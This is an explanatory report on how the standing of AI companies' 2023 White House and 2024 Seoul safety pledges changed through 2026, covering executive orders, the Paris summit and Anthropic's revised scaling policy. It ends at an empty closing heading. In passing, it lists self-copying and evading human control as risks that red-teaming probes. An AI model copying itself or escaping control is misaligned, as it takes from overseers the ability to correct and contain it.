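# How the standing of AI companies' summit pledges changed from 2023 to 2025

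## What the companies pledged in 2023 and 2024, and what was meant to follow

In 2023 and 2024, the leading AI developers made two sets of voluntary safety promises to governments. The White House commitments are eight pledges on safety, security and trust. Seven American companies made them to President Biden's administration in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the Seoul commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in May 2024. They promised to publish rules for handling the most severe risks of their own systems, and four more companies joined in February 2025.

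Between the two, in October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some reporting by AI developers compulsory. The first AI Safety Summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park in England.

Neither set of pledges is law, so the standing of each depends on who still treats it as in force and what happens to a company that breaks it. At first, that standing rested on the pledges' wording, the governments that had asked for them, the companies' willingness to affirm them publicly, and the laws and outside checks that officials said would follow.

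### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight promises:

1. Test new models for major public releases, using both staff and independent experts. The industry calls this red-teaming: people attack a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The list of concerns includes help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical machinery, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
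2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance with bounties or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated sound and images. Text is exempt.
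6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering what it can do, where it fails, what it is fit for, how it affects fairness and bias, and how it did in safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with its new model, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking number eight. Even the firmer promises left the companies in charge. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* pointed out that no outside group had to approve a model before release. Companies also had to report risks such as bias, but not eliminate them. Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in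 Context* noted that the companies had not explained how bad test results would affect a decision to release, or how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights. The question of weights already mattered, because Meta had released its Llama 2 model days before the announcement and a version without safeguards had appeared online within a day.

The pledges also covered fewer models than a casual reader would assume. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) observed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that this excluded GPT-4, then the best general-purpose system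 available. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, every leading model since then has been in scope. If it means the day of release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than a rival's without having to test it or report on it.

The September group consisted of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), uses a different threshold from the July one, based on each company's own most advanced model. This change was probably necessary, because a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build anything stronger than GPT-4 and so would have promised very little under the July wording.

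In both versions, the companies "intend" to stand by the pledges until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. Stating an intention is weaker than giving an undertaking. Neither version has an expiry date, any other clause on duration or a link to a particular presidency, so a change of government does not by itself end the pledges. The end condition is also vague, because it does not specify whether a state or European law would count, how many of the eight subjects a regulation must cover, or who decides.

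The end condition fits the way officials talked about the pledges, as a stopgap. In the July document, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. In remarks that the White House transcribed the same day, Biden called them "a promising step", said that "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" would be necessary, and promised executive action within weeks. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that "we do need legislation" (Michigan Public, 2023). NPR added that the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to account if they fell short. Zients also wanted Congress to grant the authority to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). In a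 September fact sheet, the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on its way.

Outside observers mostly accepted the idea of the pledges but doubted that companies would keep them. Scharre wanted the pledges to lead to binding regulation, and Fist asked for a way for companies to prove they had kept their promises. Ee and O'Brien thought it an open question whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

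### What Executive Order 14110 made compulsory

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Much of it consists of instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 bore most directly on the pledging companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for urgent national needs, to have the Commerce Department demand information from them.

The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) broadly defines this as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, mount powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Such a company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, what its training plans were and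 how it secured them, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and what its red-team tests found and what it had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those as well. A cluster at that minimum, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

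Section 4.2 of the executive order required companies to hand over their test results but gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release. Biden described a stronger requirement at the signing, saying that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). He also said there that Congress still needed to act.

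The order did not turn the pledges into law. Section 4.2 does not mention them. They appear in section 11, on foreign policy, where Biden told the State Department to encourage other countries to support similar voluntary commitments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also treated the order and the pledges as separate at Bletchley that week, saying that the order "builds on" the pledges and describing the result as voluntary measures coupled with reporting requirements (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Because they were separate, President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) could remove the basis for the compulsory reporting without changing the text of the pledges.

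The White House evidently did not count the order as the regulation that would end the pledges. The order's reporting duty overlapped with the promises on testing and on weights, but it obliged no company to publish anything or to pay a bounty. Nine months after the order, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced Apple as a new signatory and called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which suggests that officials considered them still in force.

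### From Bletchley to Seoul

At the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration and several companies agreed to give early access to their future models. Accounts differ on how many companies agreed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports eight, while Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four agreed to testing before release.

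The preparations for the summit mattered more for the later pledges. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand and supplied a guide to what such a policy might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Many of the companies had already promised six of the guide's nine processes in July. The first process, "responsible capability scaling", was an addition to those promises. A company using it decides in advance how much risk it will accept, ties specific precautions to each risk threshold, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the precautions are not ready. The government stressed that it was not requiring any of this.

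The idea was only months old. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates it to its own work in 2023. Anthropic had published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Sixteen companies made their pledges at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

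The main thing each company owed was a safety framework, a published document on how it would deal with severe risks. It was due by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the companies undertook to do:

- Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
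- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and watch how close a model comes to them.
- Lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below it.
- Assign staff and resources to all this, and be open with the public about how they carry it out, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

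The promise to stop is stricter than anything in the White House commitments, in which the companies agreed to test and report but not to hold a model back. However, its strength depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. Governments may give input on them "as appropriate", but the company judges whether its model has crossed one.

The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", and promised to publish any changes and their reasons. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs of the text, including the one containing the promise to stop. A company that rewrites its framework and publicly explains why can therefore argue that it is still keeping its word, at least as long as it continues to identify and manage risks in some way.

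Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments do not expire when regulation arrives, and they do not predict that it will. Some supporters did expect regulation. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the pledge, and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, hoped that it would lay a foundation for domestic regulation. When Computer Weekly asked when the British government would push for mandatory commitments, the technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the European Union had a narrower plan, to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit.

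### How far the two sets overlap

Besides the new promises, the Seoul signatories affirmed that they would implement "current best practices" and listed eight of them. These are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and often in the same words.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | For misuse, societal risks and national security | For "severe and novel threats" |
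| Information sharing | Between companies and governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | No partners or subjects given |
| Model weights | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | The same |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encourage discovery and reporting | The same |
| AI-generated audio and images | Provenance data, watermarks or both | No method given |
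| Public reports | Capabilities, limits and proper uses, with effects on fairness and bias | Capabilities, limits and proper uses |
| Research on societal risks | Including bias, discrimination and privacy | No examples given |
| Great challenges | Society's | The world's |

The words "bias", "discrimination", "fairness" and "privacy" do not appear in the Seoul text. This may be partly because the drafters shortened each pledge to a single clause, and they dropped watermarking too. But the change to the red-teaming pledge looks deliberate, because the drafters replaced a list that included societal risks with new wording about severe threats, in keeping with the rest of the document. The general promise to research societal risks survived, and in the press release Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, praised the industry's growing attention to bias.

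The Seoul commitments also differ in scope. They apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so they cover a company whose model only equals the leading ones, which the July 2023 wording did not ensure.

Nine companies are on both original lists: the first seven White House signatories, plus Cohere and IBM. Nvidia became the tenth company with both sets of commitments in 2025. If one of these companies abandoned its White House commitments, its Seoul promises to test its models, protect its weights and report on what its systems can do would remain. Those promises have no clause ending them once regulation arrives. The company would, however, lose its specific promises on bias, discrimination and privacy. Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made only the White House commitments, while xAI, Mistral and Samsung, among others, made only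 the Seoul ones.

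## How government backing for the pledges changed in 2025

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, and in his first week he removed the basis for the compulsory reporting that Biden had set up alongside the pledges. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Trump and Vance could not cancel the pledges, because the companies had made them. But most signatories of both sets of pledges are American, and they now dealt with a government that regarded Biden's AI policy as an obstacle.

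### The January orders

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump justified the revocations by criticising diversity programmes, immigration policy and "climate extremism", and gave no reason that concerned AI.

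He supplied one three days later. In the second order, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He then set out how the government should clear away what remained of Biden's order:

1. Three presidential advisers, working with the agencies, review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under it.
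2. They identify anything that conflicts, or might conflict, with the new policy.
3. The agencies suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where that takes time, the agencies grant all available exemptions until they have finished.

Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The plan came out in July 2025 and called for removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

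By December 2025, President Trump was describing his revocation of Biden's AI order in stronger terms. In a new executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a strong description of an order that mainly required AI developers to provide information.

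### What ended and what survived

The reporting duty lost its basis because, after 20 January, no order required the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers. The review also covered anything the department had already done to carry out Biden's instruction. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had relied on, is still law, so a later president could impose a similar duty.

A possible standard for the companies' tests also lost its government backing. In the 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming. Companies would then have had to report how their models did in tests based on those guidelines. The guidelines could have filled a gap in the White House commitments, in which the companies had promised to red-team their models without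 saying what would count as an adequate test. The agency's work under the order was now open to revision or withdrawal, and no company had to report results based on it to the government.

Biden had also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for companies that rent out computing power. The rules would have required these companies to report foreign customers who used it to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump's revocation removed that instruction too. It left in place the national emergency over foreign hacking that Biden had cited as grounds for the rules, and in March 2025 Trump told Congress that the emergency remained in effect.

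The pledges themselves remained in place after these changes, and neither January order mentions them. The reviews Trump ordered cover the federal government's past actions, whereas the pledges are companies' statements about their own conduct. Fifteen of the sixteen White House signatories had made their pledges before Executive Order 14110 was issued. Apple and the Seoul signatories came later, but the order did not require them to sign.

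The White House commitments last until regulation takes their place, and Trump was removing requirements, so if anything the revocation pushed the end of the pledges further away. It also left the companies as the only party likely to say whether the pledges still applied, because the new administration had neither asked for them nor disowned them.

### What Paris was meant to do about the Seoul commitments

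Government support for the Seoul commitments came from a different source, a series of international summits. The main deadline was the next summit, by which the companies' safety frameworks were due. Governments had also agreed to develop proposals on severe risks, as the UK government announced when the Seoul summit closed.

A month before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that companies report on their frameworks to the other participants, and that the summits become the main international forum for tracking such promises. Regular public scrutiny would then put some pressure on companies to keep them. The researchers also hoped for more signatories, above all from China, where Zhipu was the only company to have signed in Seoul.

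They thought securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, since asking for too much could drive participants away while a new White House administration was settling in. They also had reason to think companies would cooperate, because in November 2024 GovAI and the British government's AI Safety Institute had held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks.

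The French hosts appeared to agree, at least in what they published before the event. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by major AI companies. This was one item in "Trusted AI", one of the summit's five tracks. The hosts also said that voluntary pledges in general demanded a great deal of companies, but that no competent institution existed to check on them.

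### What the summit did with them

The 2025 Paris summit did not take stock of the companies' pledges on its main stage. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reports that no company presented its framework at the event. Companies used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products, although many had already published frameworks.

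Some of the follow-up happened elsewhere in Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recounted in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels. An OECD events calendar lists a separate meeting with a panel on safety at the leading AI developers. The official programme also included some discussion of governance, as the European Commission announced a panel there with an update on the EU's codes of practice. But a hotel presentation is a poor substitute for reporting to the governments that received the pledges, because it has no official record and ministers who stay away have no occasion to ask why a framework is late or thin.

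According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society tracker showed after the deadline that only six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments.

The leaders' declaration did mention the pledges. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and add that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". "Note" is about the weakest verb in diplomatic texts, used to acknowledge that something exists without endorsing it. The declaration's concrete plans concerned other matters, including a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The White House commitments had no formal place at the summit, and the reference to commitments "launched there" does not cover them.

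One of GovAI's hopes came partly true. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, and two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, are Chinese. They joined just as governments stopped asking earlier signatories what they had done.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

On 11 February, Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which the 2023 summit had been named for. He said conferences on new technology tended to be too self-conscious and too risk-averse. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". CIO Dive reported that he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He also criticised the EU's laws on online content and data protection, which he said burdened American companies.

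His speech targeted laws and regulators rather than company pledges like the Seoul commitments, so a company could agree with all of it and still publish a safety framework. But the US government had supported the earlier summits, and after February 2025 an American company that let its framework lapse had little reason to expect the government to complain.

Neither the US nor the UK signed the declaration, and they seem to have had nearly opposite reasons.

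The US declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so accounts of them rest on reporting and inference. CSIS understood that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the US had demanded in advance that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, the final text broke at least two of these conditions, because it refers to the UN General Assembly and AI's energy use.

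A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain said it agreed with much of the rest, and it signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports a similarly general explanation from the prime minister's office, that the text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security".

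In a letter of July 2025, Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated the British explanation almost word for word and added that Britain still intended to bring forward AI legislation. Campos and Touzet read the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley. A few days after the summit, however, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was still interested in testing dangerous models, but it had dropped the word "safety", under which it had gathered the companies' pledges.

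### Two readings of the summit

Critics saw the Paris summit as a retreat. Campos and Touzet called it a setback for global AI risk management, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Both commentaries describe how the hosts sidelined the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts surveyed the scientific evidence. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the declaration. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was among those with promises due, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

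The hosts had a serious case for widening the summit's participation and agenda. Bletchley had about 100 participants from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100. The Paris declaration was signed by 61 countries and regional blocs, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. China signed it, having not signed the Seoul declaration. The organisers pointed out in the press kit that 119 countries took part in none of the main international AI initiatives. People in those countries have an interest in AI's effects on jobs, energy and access to technology as well as in catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, wanted a shift "from science fiction to reality". Macron sought investment and announced some €109 billion of it, but he did not adopt Vance's position. DW reported that in his closing address he favoured cutting red tape but also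 said that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

Vance's American supporters welcomed the summit for other reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding", as quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, described Vance's remarks as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. These supporters and the French hosts both wanted more optimism, but they disagreed about international governance. The hosts wanted a larger role for multilateral institutions, and the US would not sign a text that gave them one.

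The wider agenda is a good explanation for why safety got a smaller share of the time, but not for why the follow-up to Seoul did not happen. The organisers had put the follow-up on that agenda, and an hour of company presentations would have displaced very little in a week of events. The critics have the better argument about the pledges, even if the hosts were right that the earlier summits had left out most of the world.

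### Where government backing went in 2026

India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Leading developers made voluntary commitments there too, on sharing aggregated data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments cover new subjects and largely omit the severe risks addressed in the Seoul promises, which they neither renew nor replace.

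The White House renewed its interest in testing the most capable models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concentrates on cyberattacks. Officials were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement.

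Two months later, leading companies went to the White House to review the resulting framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to it. Her sources said that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either criterion. They also said that it left out models whose weights anyone can download.

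The June order does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments. In practice, the framework replaces a small part of the White House commitments, the promises to test models for national security risks and to share information with the government. It does not address the promises on bias, privacy or public reporting, and its secrecy conflicts with the aim of public reporting. It also does not appear to be the regulation that would end the White House commitments, since it is voluntary and Trump disclaimed any power to license. The administration contrasted its approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation, although Biden had also begun with a voluntary agreement, which he published.

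The new arrangement may not be fully voluntary. In June 2026 the government used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Forlini reports that it also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. The government based its action against Anthropic on export law and did not invoke the pledges. The action went further than the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, and the companies that accepted the framework in August had just seen it happen. Thierer, who had praised Vance's speech in Paris, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that seemed likely to be more burdensome than Biden's approach.

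## How companies changed what they said about their pledges

After the government stopped asking about the White House commitments, their public standing depended mostly on whether the companies would still affirm them. Few companies affirmed them clearly, even before Trump took office.

### What the signatories said after the 2024 election

Soon after the November 2024 election, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the White House commitments. Its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* includes replies from seven and notes that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

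Only three replies answered the question. Scale AI said it "intends to follow through on our White House voluntary commitments", Inflection said its commitments remained, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. The other four companies were vaguer:

- OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed American leadership in AI.
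- Amazon promised "continued collaboration" with policymakers.
- Salesforce said it would keep creating guardrails for trustworthy AI.
- IBM used its reply to argue against mandatory outside audits and against talk of existential risk that it considered unscientific.

FedScoop prints nothing from Google, Meta, Apple, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir or Stability.

Silence is weak evidence that a company was backing out of its pledges, since press offices often decline to comment. Salesforce, which avoided the question, had published an update on its progress that same autumn. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published emails in which someone asked Amazon in December 2024 for a statement on its voluntary pledges. An Amazon press officer replied that the company was working on an answer but still waiting for information, which suggests that Amazon had not disowned the pledges.

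Still, these companies could easily have said yes, and four of them replied without doing so. They probably saw nothing to gain from affirming a Biden initiative by name just as Trump was returning to office. Their reluctance may not have affected their work. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered.

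### The removal from Anthropic's website

Anthropic launched a web page to track its promises at about the time it declined to answer FedScoop. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the page detailed 72 promises made over the previous sixteen months. That period goes back to July 2023, the month of the White House commitments. The company's policy chief described the page as an effort to "walk the walk when you talk the talk".

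By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the page, which it had renamed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, pointed out the removal in a series of posts on X. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the group found that the deleted material included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Promises about AI-generated sexual abuse images remained on the page.

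Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to the posts. "This isn't a change in substance," he wrote, adding that the company was working on a fix and that "we continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech also paraphrased him as saying the removal was unintentional, though he does not say so in the words it quotes.

Anthropic later put the commitments back. Anthropic (2025), the version of the page dated 28 August 2025, lists them fourth of eight sets of voluntary commitments, just after two sets from Seoul. They may have returned much earlier. Anthropic (2024), a copy dated 19 November 2024, has the same list, but it also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project launched in February 2025. The copy must therefore be more recent than its date, and comes either from just before the removal or from after the commitments had returned. They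 were missing for at most about six months after the Midas Project's posts.

It is unconfirmed whether the list still includes the White House commitments in 2026. In the version dated 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) tagged most sections of the page with related pledges, but no tag names these commitments. This is weak evidence that they were removed, because the August 2025 version had no such tag either and still included them in the list at the end.

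The reason for the removal is also unknown. Political caution could explain it, but a botched redesign would explain the evidence at least as well. The removal came within weeks of Trump's January orders, and People of Color in Tech noted that several technology companies were then deleting language about diversity from their websites. Bias and discrimination were the parts of the pledges the new administration was least likely to welcome. But Anthropic did not simply remove all of Biden's initiatives, since the page kept the promises on sexual images, which were also commitments to his White House. Anthropic also restored the list while Trump was in office. By August 2025 the same page mentioned the company's part in a Trump White House education initiative, the Pledge to America's Youth, so Anthropic evidently saw no problem in listing both.

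There is no sign that Anthropic had renounced the pledges. Clark publicly affirmed them within days of the reports, though the company had been unwilling to do so when FedScoop asked.

### The promise to halt that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a much more substantial change, which it announced openly. On 24 February 2026, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it cites as meeting its Seoul commitments.

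Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version removes this language and divides the old promises in two.

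Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever its competitors do. These are mostly ones it already has, such as its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt such measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

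In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining why it is going ahead with them. It will also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. If a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable.

Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception from the start. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund criticise the company for letting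 people believe that the promise was binding.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the world would not be safer if it paused while others carried on, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", so here the change in Washington did affect what a company was willing to promise.

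Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger enormous costs or even a pause, which put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky does not believe this led them to make unreasonable judgements. But a rule is bad if it gives a company a strong motive to understate a danger that the company itself measures.

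Critics mostly accepted that the competition was real but rejected the conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development creates pressure to weaken them again. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, argued that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and that the remedy is to set standards for everyone. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots cause now, and that the company was dropping only a "veneer of safety".

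Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it. They worry that releasing a dangerous model would now cause less outcry, because Anthropic could call the danger unacceptable and defend the release in a Risk Report, whereas before it would have been breaking a promise to pause. This concerns them less than it does other critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that the new reports depend largely on Anthropic's own judgement, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. On balance, they would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

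They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The company has called for regulation in a statement on its donation to Public First Action, arguing that transparency is insufficient and that governments should be able to verify safety claims and block dangerous models.

Landymore suspects that pressure from the Pentagon was another motive. On the day the policy came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave Anthropic's chief executive an ultimatum to relax the limits on military use of its models. But that dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so changing the promise to pause would have been an unlikely way to placate the Pentagon. Anthropic went on to refuse the demands, and on 5 March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to the Center for AI Safety.

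### How the revision fits the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's revised policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, because it allows the company to report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. The revision does not conflict with the White House commitments, which never included a promise to hold a model back.

Anthropic's best defence is the Seoul clause on evolving approaches, since the company published the change and explained its reasons at length. But if a company can drop the promise to stop just by explaining why, the strictest part of the Seoul commitments in effect only requires companies to give notice.

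The argument about acting alone also fits poorly with the Seoul text, in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all made the same promise as Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment to halt was therefore not unilateral on paper, and calling it unilateral assumes that the other companies would not keep theirs.

Anthropic has not withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. Its July 2026 page mentions the February revision and still links the policy to the commitments. They remain on the company's website, but it no longer promises to meet their most demanding requirement. In 2025, by contrast, it removed a set of pledges from its website but said it still followed them.

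### What other signatories did

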